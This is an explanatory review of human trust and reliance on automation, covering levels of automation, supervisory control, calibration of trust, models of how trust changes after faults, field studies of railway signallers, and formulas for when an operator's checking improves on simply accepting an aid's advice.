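# Trust and appropriate reliance on automation as levels of automation rise in complex socio-technical systems

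## What automation levels, trust and appropriate reliance mean

Automation is technology that gathers information, analyses it, makes decisions or carries out actions that a person would otherwise perform. Examples include autopilots, ships' navigation systems, chemical plant controllers and driver assistance in cars. People still monitor all these systems and have to judge when to let the automation work and when to step in. Researchers on trust in automation study how people make that judgement and why they often rely on automation too much or too little. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means relying on automation when, and only when, doing so gives the better result.

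The subject belongs to human factors, the field concerned with how well equipment and people suit each other. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes three waves of work in the field since the Second World War. Researchers first studied the layout of displays and controls, then how a person and a machine behave when steering something together, and then computers that could do the steering themselves. Most of the vocabulary below dates from the third wave.

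### Supervisory control

Supervisory control means overseeing an automated process instead of running it by hand. The name comes from the workplace, where, as Sheridan and Hennessy explain, a manager gives general directions, and staff turn them into detailed actions and summarise what happened for the manager. A computer can take the place of the staff. In the strict sense, the computer must close a control loop itself, with only a blanket authorisation from the supervisor. It measures the state of the process through sensors, acts on it, measures again and corrects. A looser sense also includes computers that only condense data into a display, or translate a command into detailed movements without immediate feedback. The two can look identical to the supervisor, because everything passes through the computer in both cases.

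In each cycle of work, the supervisor plans what the system should do, instructs the computer, monitors the execution while making small adjustments, intervenes when the automatic control is not good enough, and learns from the outcome for the next plan. The supervisor repeats the monitoring and adjusting quickly, while learning feeds back into planning only over long periods. The simplest case is a lift attendant who sees a late passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors. In a nuclear power station, electronic safeguards start the most urgent emergency measures, such as injecting coolant, while the human supervisor takes the follow-up actions and handles less threatening failures entirely.

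### What makes such a system complex

Most of the research concerns large socio-technical systems, in which people, machines, procedures and organisations together produce the result. These are harder to supervise than a lift door, where the attendant can see everything that matters. Sheridan and Hennessy say the complexity of a supervisory system depends on how many levels and subsystems it has, how long information or commands take to travel, how uncertain one part's response to another is, and how much the parts are coupled.

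The sociologist Charles Perrow developed Normal Accident Theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarizes the theory's two main ideas, tight coupling and interactive complexity. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly alters the state of many others. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. According to *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, four failures coincided at Three Mile Island. Three of them had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any of the four alone. Together they produced correct but misleading indications, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

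Accidents of this kind are rare because they require a particular combination of conditions. Operators may work for years without encountering one, so they learn very little about how the automation fails, even as they become familiar with how it behaves when it works.

Several people usually share control as well. In air traffic control, for example, controllers hand a flight from one to the next as it crosses between sectors of airspace, while the pilots fly it. Perrow's theory contains a dilemma about which of the people sharing control should have authority. Tight coupling favours central command, because processes run fast and only the top of the organisation can see the whole system. But when failures interact unexpectedly, authority is better placed with the people closest to the equipment, because only they can make sense of several small failures at once.

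Designers have some choice over how complex a system becomes. Perrow concluded that accidents are inevitable where tight coupling and interactive complexity occur together, and that society should abandon, scale back or redesign the most dangerous systems of this kind. Dulac and colleagues find this too pessimistic. They argue that the only engineering remedy Perrow considered was redundancy, which adds complexity, and that designers can also loosen the coupling. In air traffic control, their example, limited, carefully controlled handovers between sectors and ample space between aircraft give controllers time to correct mistakes. Pressure to reduce this slack comes from the wish to get more capacity out of the same airspace, which the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) lists among the main reasons for automating.

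### Ten levels

The best-known scale of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Its ten levels differ in how they divide decision-making between a person and a computer.

| Level | The computer's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | None |
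| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it decides to | Hears of the action if the computer reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | May ask |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Hears of the action afterwards |
| 6 | Acts after a limited time unless it receives a veto | May veto within that time |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion once the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Decides |
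| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Decides |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Decides |
| 1 | Gives no help | Does everything |

The steps between levels change different things. Up to level 4, the levels differ in how much help the person gets in choosing. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person agrees, whereas at level 6 it acts unless the person objects, so silence counts as consent. From level 7 upwards the computer acts whether or not the person agrees, and the levels differ only in what it tells the person.

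The scale also omits the large amount of work a computer can do before anyone makes a choice. The National Research Council panel therefore added a separate scale for information. Two years later, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. They argued that automation changes what people do and does not simply replace it, and they meant the model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far.

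### One conflict through four stages

Air traffic controllers call it a conflict when two aircraft at the same altitude are on paths that will bring them closer together than the rules allow. Someone has to notice the conflict, judge how urgent it is, think of a remedy and get the pilots to carry it out.

Acquiring information means bringing the relevant facts to the controller's attention. With little automation, the controller scans every aircraft on the display and picks out the pair. A modest aid highlights the two and greys out the rest. A stronger one removes the other aircraft from the display, so the controller can no longer spot a pair the filter has missed.

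Analysis combines those facts. The computer uses the position, heading and speed of each aircraft to calculate the time until they meet, and it may convert that time into a priority score so that the controller knows which of several conflicts to deal with first. It can also estimate how certain the result is, but the controller still has to think of a solution.

The ten-level scale applies to the next stage, choosing an action. At level 2 the computer lists every workable manoeuvre. At level 4 it proposes one, such as a left turn for the faster aircraft. At level 6 it sends the instruction to turn unless the controller objects in time.

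The controller can carry out the action by speaking the instruction over the radio, or by pressing a key that sends the computer's proposal to the cockpit by data link, a digital channel. The National Research Council recognises only two levels for this step, manual and automated. The controller can choose between them only at the lower levels of decision automation, because at higher levels the computer executes the option it has selected.

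The stages can be automated largely independently. A computer can do all the analysis and leave the decision entirely to a human, or a controller can spot a conflict unaided and let a machine choose the manoeuvre. The panel thought the level of automation for decisions should depend on how uncertain their consequences are. Handing an aircraft over to the next controller is predictable and carries little risk. An instruction to turn is less certain, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly, so the panel wanted less automation for such decisions. It therefore favoured a high level of automation for information, along with aids that help controllers choose, including aids for resolving conflicts.

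### Degree of automation, and why it is only a rank

Stages and levels together give the degree of automation, which rises when the machine has more authority within a stage or takes on later stages. A system can be described by its level at each of the four stages in order, with 0 for manual, 1 for low and 2 for high. A system that filters traffic thoroughly and does a little analysis is then (2, 1, 0, 0). The degree rises if the analysis improves, giving (2, 2, 0, 0), and rises again if the system also lists suggested manoeuvres, giving (2, 2, 1, 0). These comparisons are uncontroversial because each new system does everything its predecessor did and more.

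The digits don't measure the size of each step, and adding them would be meaningless because gains in analysis and gains in decision-making have no common unit. Researchers who pool experiments avoid this problem by ranking the conditions within each experiment, with manual work as 0. A rank of 2 in a cockpit study may then describe a quite different machine from a rank of 2 in a chemical plant study. The National Research Council panel was more cautious and did not intend its scales even as an ordering, describing them as qualitative and relative.

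Some pairs of systems cannot be ranked by how automated they are. The system (2, 2, 0, 0) works out times and priorities for every conflict but leaves the remedy to the controller, while (2, 1, 1, 0) only flags converging aircraft but also offers a list of manoeuvres. The first has the better analysis, but only the second helps with the decision. Calling either one more automated would require weighing analysis against decision support, and a rank order doesn't provide those weights. A designer choosing between them has to look at how people perform with each, both when it works and when it fails.

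### Trust and reliance

To explain why a controller accepts or ignores a manoeuvre suggested on screen, researchers need to distinguish trust from reliance. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the automation do the task or acting on its advice.

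Researchers disagree about whether to define trust as an attitude. The most widely used definition in research on trust between people, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published in 1995, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. Other authors treat trust as the state of risk that follows from acting. Lee and See's narrower definition of trust as an attitude draws on a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. A researcher who measured trust by counting how often people switch the machine on would record both cases as distrust.

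The usual names for the two kinds of inappropriate reliance, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying on automation when one should not. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation when one should rely on it, as when operators in some paper mills refused automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Lee and See concede that these terms simplify reliance by treating it as all or nothing, since automation often has many modes and people rely on it by degrees.

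Complacency is checking automation less than its chance of failure warrants, so a pilot who only occasionally checks a very reliable instrument is not necessarily complacent. Complacency also differs from a trusting disposition. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which automation of constant reliability sometimes failed. People who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of the failures, against 18.7 per cent for the others. Lee and See tentatively suggest that this may be because trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

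Other terms describe the state of the person supervising the automation. Workload is the demand a task makes on limited mental capacity. Overload exceeds that capacity, and underload leaves too little to do. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. For example, the controller sees two tracks, realises that they are converging, and foresees where they will be in five minutes. A mental model is a person's internal account of how a system works, which they carry from one situation to the next and use to predict what the system will do. A controller might believe that the conflict detector allows for planned turns. If it actually projects every aircraft straight ahead, the controller can understand the traffic perfectly and still not understand the next alarm.

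### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Sheridan and Hennessy point out that operators act on how trustworthy they perceive a system to be, not on how trustworthy it is. Misuse and disuse therefore depend partly on how accurate that perception is. People base their trust on the machine's record, how it works and the purpose its designers intended. Lee and See distinguish three properties of trust that matches the machine well, which a hypothetical conflict detector can illustrate.

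Calibration is how closely a person's trust in automation matches what the automation can do. If a conflict detector catches 90 of every 100 conflicts, a controller who expects it to catch about 90 has well-calibrated trust. A controller who expects it to catch all 100 overtrusts it and may stop looking for conflicts, while one who expects it to catch 50 distrusts it and will probably redo its work.

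Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If three versions of the detector catch 60, 80 and 99 of every 100 conflicts, and a controller expects them to catch 78, 80 and 82, the controller's trust has poor resolution because it barely changes despite large differences in capability. The controller's expectations are still almost exactly right on average, so researchers who looked only at averages would miss the problem.

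Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the automation or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a controller may trust the system to find conflicts but be much warier of the manoeuvres it suggests. With high temporal specificity, the controller's trust changes as the system's performance changes. For example, when thunderstorms push aircraft off their planned routes, the system's conflict predictions get worse, and the controller relies on them less until the weather clears. With low temporal specificity, only a long run of good or bad performance shifts the controller's trust.

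These examples are simple because a detection rate puts trust and capability on the same scale. The capability of real automation can seldom be expressed as a single number, so anyone who says that a person's trust is well calibrated needs to specify the task and conditions.

### Bainbridge's ironies

People need knowledge and skill to match their trust to a machine and to take over when it fails, and they acquire both largely by doing the work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation takes that work away even though people still need to be able to do it. She wrote mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She described designers who regard the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the role by automating what they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not think how to automate, an arbitrary collection that includes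 watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

Taking over from automation requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output smoothly and quickly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing around its target. Bainbridge observed that a formerly experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one after a long period of monitoring. Takeover is also likely to happen when something is wrong with the process, so it demands more skill than usual. The operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators would sometimes arrive a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who must step in at once doesn't have that time.

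Monitoring is no easier. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. The operator also cannot check each decision as the computer makes it, because the company installed the computer to do the job better than the operator does. The operator can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable.

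In a paper of a few pages, Bainbridge reasons from other people's studies and from cases in industry, but does not measure how often the problems she describes lead to failure. She predicts that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely need to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training, which could disappoint anyone hoping to save money on staff.

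## How trust forms, and how its basis shifts as automation takes on more tasks

The operators Bainbridge describes can judge only whether the computer's decisions look acceptable, and that judgement depends on what they already expect of the computer. Lee and See describe a loop in which such expectations form and change, and trust can change whenever the machine does something the person can observe.

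### From information to reliance and back

An air traffic controller with a new tool that proposes turns to keep aircraft apart learns about it from training, colleagues' gossip and the display. The controller then forms beliefs about the tool, for example that it handles crossing traffic well but doesn't account for storms. These beliefs shape trust, which shapes the intention to rely on the tool, which leads to reliance, as in the sequence from social psychology. The intention also depends on how busy the controller is, how risky the situation seems and how confident the controller feels without the tool. If the controller relies on the tool, its behaviour provides new information and the process starts again.

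A controller who distrusts an automated tool will seldom use it, so they see little of what it can do and have no reason to trust it more, even if it has improved. High trust can also sustain itself. Lee and See point out that people may check automation less often when they trust it highly, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults.

Two people who start with almost the same trust in automation can end up trusting it to very different degrees if only one of them is willing to switch it on, because the other never sees it work. Lee and See think this may explain why people's trust varies so much, and why operators in experiments tend to settle into fully automatic or fully manual control. Operators can break this pattern by deliberately exploring how the automation behaves, even when they know performance will suffer for a while.

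Operators who distrust automation can regain trust more easily if they can see how well it performs without relying on it. An operator can ignore a system that marks possible targets on an image and still see how often the marks are right. But an automatic pump controller does nothing while the operator runs the pump by hand, so the operator cannot learn whether it has improved. Lee and See suggest this may be one reason trust did not fully recover in one experiment when the automation became more reliable.

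### Performance, process and purpose

Trust in automation can rest on its performance, its process or its purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable and predictable it has been. Process is how it works, particularly whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it as they intended. An air traffic controller might trust a tool because its last fifty proposals were good, because it takes each aircraft's planned turns into account, or because its makers designed it for this kind of airspace.

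Lee and See match these bases to three from research on trust between people: ability, integrity and benevolence. Purpose fits least well, because a machine has no intentions towards its user. Its purpose is its designers', although people may attribute motives to a machine that talks.

People also infer one basis for trust from another. They take a good record as evidence that the algorithm is sound, and if they understand the algorithm, they can estimate how it will perform in conditions the record does not cover. Trust tends to be stable when it has several bases but can collapse quickly when it has only one.

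In a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with high faith in it, and its dependability and predictability became important only later. This reversed the order proposed by an early theory, which held that trust in machines develops as it does in close relationships, beginning with predictability and ending in faith. Lee and See conclude that trust develops from whatever information is available. New automation has no record in its workplace, so its first operators have to base their trust on its purpose or on other people's assurances.

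### Reasoning, resemblance and feeling

The same information can affect trust by analytic, analogical or affective routes. On the analytic route, a person weighs evidence about the machine and estimates how likely it is to succeed. Lee and See consider this a useful standard for how much trust is justified, but doubt that people usually form trust this way, since even experts seldom make such calculations.

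The analogical route takes less effort. People judge an agent by its category, by rules or by its reputation. They trust an unfamiliar engineer, for example, because they trust the education and regulation behind the profession. Gossip works similarly. In an experiment by Bliss and colleagues, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but a rumour that understated how often they occurred counteracted the effect. This kind of trust can fail suddenly in abnormal situations, when the usual rules no longer hold.

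Trust also forms through feeling, the affective route. An operator whose plant had moved to computer control told the researcher Shoshana Zuboff that they used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire, and felt uncomfortable being away from both. Lee and See think that feeling influences reasoning about trust more than the reverse. Their main evidence comes from gambling experiments, in which healthy people showed a physical stress response and began to avoid risky choices before they could say which choices were risky. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex could still reason but kept choosing badly. No one in these experiments was supervising a machine, so applying the result to automation is an inference.

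### The person, the situation and the machine

Hoff and Bashir's 2015 review, *Trust in automation*, divides trust into three kinds according to what influences it (summarised in *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018). Dispositional trust depends on the person, including their personality, background and abilities. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as task complexity and workload. Learned trust depends on the automation itself, including its behaviour, reliability and transparency. Disposition sets the starting point of the loop, and learned trust changes with each turn. Research on trust between people suggests that disposition matters most at the beginning, when there is little else to go on.

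*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) gives a rough estimate of how much these influences matter, based on 30 studies that compared trust between conditions and 16 that reported correlations. Characteristics of the automation had an average correlation of 0.41 with trust, against 0.16 for characteristics of people. Squaring these correlations gives about 17 per cent and less than 3 per cent of the variation in trust. In the studies that compared conditions, however, the effects were almost equal, at 0.53 standard deviations for the automation and 0.49 for people, so it is not clear that the automation matters much more than the person using it. There were too few studies of environmental factors to calculate an effect, so situational trust has the least evidence.

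### Faults and recovery in a pasteurisation plant

The best-known experiments on how trust changes over time used a simulated pasteurisation plant. John Lee and Neville Moray let each operator run three parts of the plant manually or assign them to automatic controllers. They introduced faults and asked operators to rate their trust and their confidence in their own manual control. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four such experiments. In the first, brief and lasting faults both had effects on trust that spread over several trials.

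Lee and Moray summarised the pattern in an equation. Its core can be written as

T(t) = a × T(t − 1) + b × P(t) − c × F(t) + e(t)

T(t) is the operator's trust on trial t, and T(t − 1) is their trust on the previous trial. P(t) is how well the plant performed, F(t) is the size of any fault, and e(t) is the part of trust that the other terms don't explain. The weights a, b and c are estimated from the data, and a, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of trust that carries over from one trial to the next. The full equation also includes performance and faults on the previous trial, but nothing earlier. Raeth and Reising (1998), in "Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation", explain that Lee and Moray tried adding earlier trials and found that they did not improve the fit.

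An example with invented numbers shows how a fault affects trust in the equation. Suppose trust is steady at 80 out of 100, a is 0.6, and constant good performance adds 32 points on every trial. Without a fault, trust stays at 0.6 × 80 + 32 = 80. A fault then lowers trust by 20 points, to 60. Engineers repair it before the next trial, but trust recovers only to 0.6 × 60 + 32 = 68, because the operator carries over the lower trust from the previous trial. Trust then climbs to 72.8, 75.7 and 77.4. Each trial closes 40 per cent of the remaining gap, so the operator is still slightly wary several trials after the automation has returned to normal.

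If the fault is permanent, trust falls to 60, then 48, then 40.8, and eventually settles at 30. Real operators' trust, however, recovered from a lasting fault once they understood it and learned to work around it. The equation can reproduce such a recovery only through the performance term, as the plant starts running well again.

Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error. Faults also tend to reduce trust only in the part of the system where they occur. When one automatic controller failed, operators did not lose trust in similar controllers that worked independently. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003), a review for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes exceptions. In one of Muir and Moray's experiments, a faulty pump display also reduced trust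 in the pump's control system, which was working properly. Distrust of this kind can lead operators to override good decisions.

Early experience has a lasting effect on trust. Lee and See cite an experiment by Fox and Boehm-Davis in which people still trusted and used automation less when its reliability started low and then improved. Trust held up better when reliability started high and then declined. The equation does not easily explain this result, because it implies that the influence of early trials should soon fade. The loop explains it better, since people who stop using the automation do not see that it has improved.

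### Confidence in oneself

In Lee's second experiment, operators' choice between manual and automatic control of the plant depended on both their trust in the controllers and their self-confidence. They tended to take over when they trusted a controller less than they trusted themselves. A time-series model that included trust, self-confidence and a personal bias for each operator accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in use of the three controllers, with the biases contributing to these figures. A third experiment with different faults gave similar results, and the biases matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation.

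According to Kelly and colleagues, trust in automation falls when the system makes mistakes or appears to, while operators' self-confidence falls when they have accidents of their own. Self-confidence can change how people respond to a machine's errors. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew well than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

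People may also misjudge their own ability. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well. Someone can therefore judge the machine correctly and still rely on it too little, which is one reason trust alone is a poor guide to whether people will use automation.

### Memory, and unequal gains and losses

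Lee and Moray's equation fits the data but doesn't explain what happens in the operator's mind. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) argue in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* that ordinary learning and memory are enough to explain it. Their computer model stores each experience as a situation, a choice and an outcome. For each new decision, it combines the outcomes of similar past experiences, giving more weight to recent and frequent ones, and relies on the automation if the expected result is better than that of the alternatives.

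The model is based on a search task in which participants looked for a target in an aerial image and chose between two helpers. An automated assistant pointed to a location immediately but was right only 70 per cent of the time, while a human commander was always right but took five seconds. The model reproduced people's choices well, and its estimate of the assistant's reliability was close to participants' ratings. Memories in the model fade more slowly than trust does in Lee and Moray's equation, so an old failure can still affect a decision if the present situation resembles it.

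In Lee and Moray's equation, the same share of trust carries over whether the automation is doing well or badly. Many people think trust is lost quickly and gained slowly, which would require different rates. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* with a switched linear model, which has two equations much like Lee and Moray's. One applies when the automation is doing better than its longer-term average and the other when it is doing worse, and each has its own weights for past trust and current performance.

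Williams and colleagues had 51 people supervise a simulated group of robots searching for 30 survivors. The robots moved in a ring, and the supervisor set its width. A wide ring covered the area faster but was more likely to miss survivors. As they worked, participants reported rises and falls in their trust and solved simple subtraction problems. Williams and colleagues fitted the model to one session and tested it on the next.

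The participants fell into three groups. About 33 per cent were pessimistic, meaning their trust adjusted several times faster when the robots were doing badly than when they were doing well. Another 8 per cent were optimistic and showed the opposite pattern. The remaining 59 per cent were ambivalent. Their past trust carried over at nearly the same rate in good and bad spells, but their trust reacted almost three times as strongly to a shortfall in performance as to an equal improvement. Separate models for each group had smaller worst-case errors than one model for everyone.

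The groups are less certain than the percentages suggest. The optimistic group contains only about four people, and Williams and colleagues chose three groups because any more would have left some with a single member. The pessimistic group's negative weight on performance is also hard to interpret because, taken literally, it means a larger shortfall would increase trust. The experiment supports the idea that people differ in how they gain and lose trust, but it does not establish how common each pattern is.

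### When a fault goes unnoticed

A fault affects a person's trust only if they get some information about it. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a test system that compares a person's trust in a chatbot with the chatbot's trustworthiness as they work together. Fifteen people used it for tasks in hiring, finance or law, over 144 recorded steps. A hidden observer sometimes inserted flaws into the chatbot's answers and lowered its trustworthiness score accordingly. The observer did this 25 times, and in 16 of those cases the person's trust score did not change.

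One session in the legal scenario included both outcomes. After the first flaw, the chatbot's score fell from 0.925 to 0.730, but the participant's trust score did not change. After a later flaw lowered the chatbot's score to 0.492, the participant's trust score fell from 0.876 to 0.650. This drop appeared one step after the chatbot's because the system records a flaw before the participant sees the answer. The count of 16 allows for this delay.

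The trust score depends mainly on whether the person accepted the answer, so mild doubt hardly affects it, and the result does not show that people are indifferent to errors. The chatbot's score came from an observer's judgement, and its starting value of 0.925 came from a general test of the language model, not from the tasks in the study. Ding and colleagues say that their findings describe the test system, not its users. The contrast with the pasteurisation plant is still plausible, because a faulty pump visibly disturbs the plant, whereas a wrong legal answer can look just like a right one.

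### What trust needs as automation does more

Trust facilitation is the use of design, training and organisational measures to help warranted trust develop. As the degree of automation rises, operators can usually find out less for themselves, which changes what these measures need to provide. The table applies this idea to air traffic control.

| What the automation does | What the controller can check | What trust facilitation must supply |
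|---|---|---|
| Highlights two converging aircraft | Their positions and paths, on the same screen | A track record, which the controller can also build up personally |
| Hides aircraft that it treats as irrelevant | Only the aircraft that remain | The rules for hiding aircraft, and evidence of how often it hides the wrong ones |
| Calculates the time until two aircraft meet | The result, against a rough estimate | A track record, and the assumptions behind the calculation |
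| Proposes one turn | Whether the turn looks safe, but not how other turns would have worked out | The reasons for the proposal, and the aims it serves |
| Sends the instruction to turn | The outcome, perhaps too late to change it | Understanding of process and purpose, and outside assurance before first use |

When a system highlights aircraft, a controller can still compare them with the rest of the traffic and learn over many cases how reliable the highlighting is. The system's track record is enough to justify trust because the controller can keep checking it. Once a system hides aircraft, the controller can no longer check it. The basis for trust therefore depends on whether the controller can check the result. The stage of automation is only a rough guide to this, since both systems just gather information.

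Checking is even harder once the automation makes decisions. If a controller follows a proposed turn and the aircraft pass safely, they do not find out whether another turn would have saved fuel or left more room. A controller who understands the tool's reasoning can at least recognise situations it was not designed for. When the automation also carries out its decisions, the controller cannot learn how it behaves without letting it act, and a first mistake could be serious. Other people then have to gain that experience by testing the system, certifying it and monitoring it in service, so the controller's trust in the automation comes to depend partly on trust in those people.

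Direct evidence supports parts of the progression in the table. Operators cannot observe a controller that is switched off, and Muir and Moray's experiment showed that a description of a system's purpose can support trust before the system has a track record. The progression as a whole is an inference, because none of the experiments described above compared the basis of people's trust across systems with different degrees of automation.

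An example from air traffic control suggests that the progression is too simple at low levels of automation, where understanding the system can matter even though people can check its results. Short-term conflict alert warns controllers of a conflict but leaves the remedy to them, so their trust should depend on its track record. Yet Kelly and colleagues report that controllers came to rely on it despite its known reliability problems. They conclude that controllers will trust automation if they understand its limitations and can see its benefits. Outside assurance also played a part. In Britain, the system went through extensive trials before it entered service in 1996, followed by regular evaluations and surveys of controllers.

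At higher degrees of automation, making the process understandable may conflict with making it perform well. The best algorithms can be extremely hard to understand, and Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable algorithm may sometimes give better overall results because people can tell when to rely on it. The section on transparency covers how much displays can ease this conflict.

### A test on the railway

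Most of these findings come from laboratories, where participants have little time to get to know the automation. Balfe and colleagues instead studied experienced railway signallers in four British control centres. The signallers supervised Automatic Route Setting, which chooses and sets train routes according to the timetable and decides which delayed train should go first. It can run all the timetabled trains in normal conditions. Because it both makes decisions and carries them out, it is a useful test of whether understanding matters at a high degree of automation.

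The system does not indicate which route it will set next, so signallers have to anticipate its decisions. They can step in by setting a route first or by switching off the automation for one section of track. Balfe and colleagues watched 21 signallers in 24 sessions of 90 minutes and recorded their activity every five seconds. On average, the signallers spent 48 per cent of the time only monitoring, 9 per cent intervening and 22 per cent on things unrelated to signalling. Afterwards they rated their agreement with 19 statements about the system, such as "I understand how ARS works".

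Signallers on the same workstation behaved very differently, even though the traffic was nearly identical. Balfe and colleagues compared those who intervened least with those who intervened most. The low-intervention group reported more trust in the system and said they better understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. They also found it more predictable and reliable. The two groups did not differ in how competent they thought the system was, although laboratory studies had found that competence was one of the most important influences on trust. Trust ratings were unrelated to how much time signallers spent monitoring.

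This fits the idea that people need to understand the process when automation decides and acts, but there are reasons for caution. The comparison was small, with eight signallers in the low group and five in the high group. Balfe and colleagues tested 19 statements against three kinds of activity and found nine differences, of which about three would be expected by chance alone. Competence may have made no difference because the signallers agreed about it. All of them thought the system performed well in normal conditions, and they strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption. A factor on which everyone agrees cannot explain why some people intervene more than others, even if it matters a great deal to all of them.

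The ratings of understanding may also partly reflect a general liking for the system. Signallers who intervened less were more likely to agree that the system "gives explicit information on its intended actions", although it does not show which route it will set. The study did not test whether these signallers understood the system better, or establish whether the extra interventions by other signallers were unnecessary. Balfe and colleagues count those interventions as disuse, but acknowledge that some signallers may have been stepping in early to prevent problems.

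## When reliance is appropriate, and why trust predicts it poorly

Interventions like the railway signallers' can correct the automation's bad decisions or spoil its good ones, so their value depends on how often each happens.

### When checking beats accepting everything

Suppose an aid gives advice on many similar cases. Let r be its reliability, meaning the share of cases in which its advice is right. Let c be the share of its errors that the operator catches and corrects, and f the share of its correct advice that the operator wrongly rejects. The operator reaches the right answer either by accepting right advice or by correcting wrong advice, so

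accuracy = r(1 − f) + (1 − r)c

An operator who accepts everything has an accuracy of r. Subtracting r from the formula leaves (1 − r)c − rf, so checking improves accuracy only if

(1 − r)c > rf

The left side is the share of cases the operator repairs, and the right side is the share the operator spoils.

Suppose an aid is right 90 per cent of the time and its operator catches half of its errors. In 100 cases, the aid makes 10 errors and the operator corrects 5. If the operator also rejects 5 per cent of the 90 correct answers, they spoil 4.5 cases, and accuracy is 90.5 per cent. If they reject 10 per cent, they spoil 9 cases, and accuracy falls to 86 per cent, below the 90 per cent they would get by accepting every answer.

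| Aid's reliability (r) | Errors caught (c) | Correct advice rejected (f) | Accuracy with checking | Accuracy if the operator accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 5% | 90.5% | 90% |
| 90% | 50% | 10% | 86% | 90% |
| 99% | 50% | 5% | 94.55% | 99% |
| 99% | 50% | 0.5% | 99.005% | 99% |

People often fail to satisfy this inequality. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) cites several experiments in which people working with an aid were less accurate than the aid alone because they failed to recognise when it was right.

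In probability matching, people follow an aid about as often as it is right. Suppose someone follows a 90 per cent reliable aid in 90 per cent of cases but picks those cases at random. They reject a tenth of its correct advice and a tenth of its errors. If there are only two possible answers, they are right in 82 per cent of cases, 81 per cent from accepting correct advice and 1 per cent from rejecting wrong advice. They would be right in 90 per cent of cases if they accepted everything. Knowing how reliable an aid is doesn't help people override it unless they can also tell which pieces of advice are wrong.

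Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they seldom are. Let A be the cost of leaving an error by the aid uncorrected, B the cost of rejecting correct advice, and k the cost of making one check. Checking is then worthwhile if

(1 − r)cA > rfB + k

Suppose an aid is 99 per cent reliable, and an operator who checks its advice catches half the errors but rejects 5 per cent of the correct advice. Checking then lowers accuracy by more than four percentage points. If checking takes no time or effort, it is still worthwhile when an uncorrected error does at least about 10 times as much harm as a needless rejection. An air traffic controller might reasonably think a missed conflict is far more than 10 times as bad as an unnecessary turn. If the ratio is 20 to 1, the burden of each check must be less than about a twentieth of the harm of a needless rejection, because the operator has to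 make 100 checks to correct an average of half an error.

### Why good intervention gets harder as automation improves

Suppose an aid is correct with probability r, an operator catches a fraction c of its errors, and rejecting a correct output is as harmful as accepting a wrong one. The operator then does better than accepting every output only if they reject less than (1 − r)c/r of the correct ones. For an operator who catches half the errors, this limit is 5.6 per cent when the aid is 90 per cent reliable and 0.5 per cent when it is 99 per cent reliable, so operators need to intervene much more accurately as automation improves.

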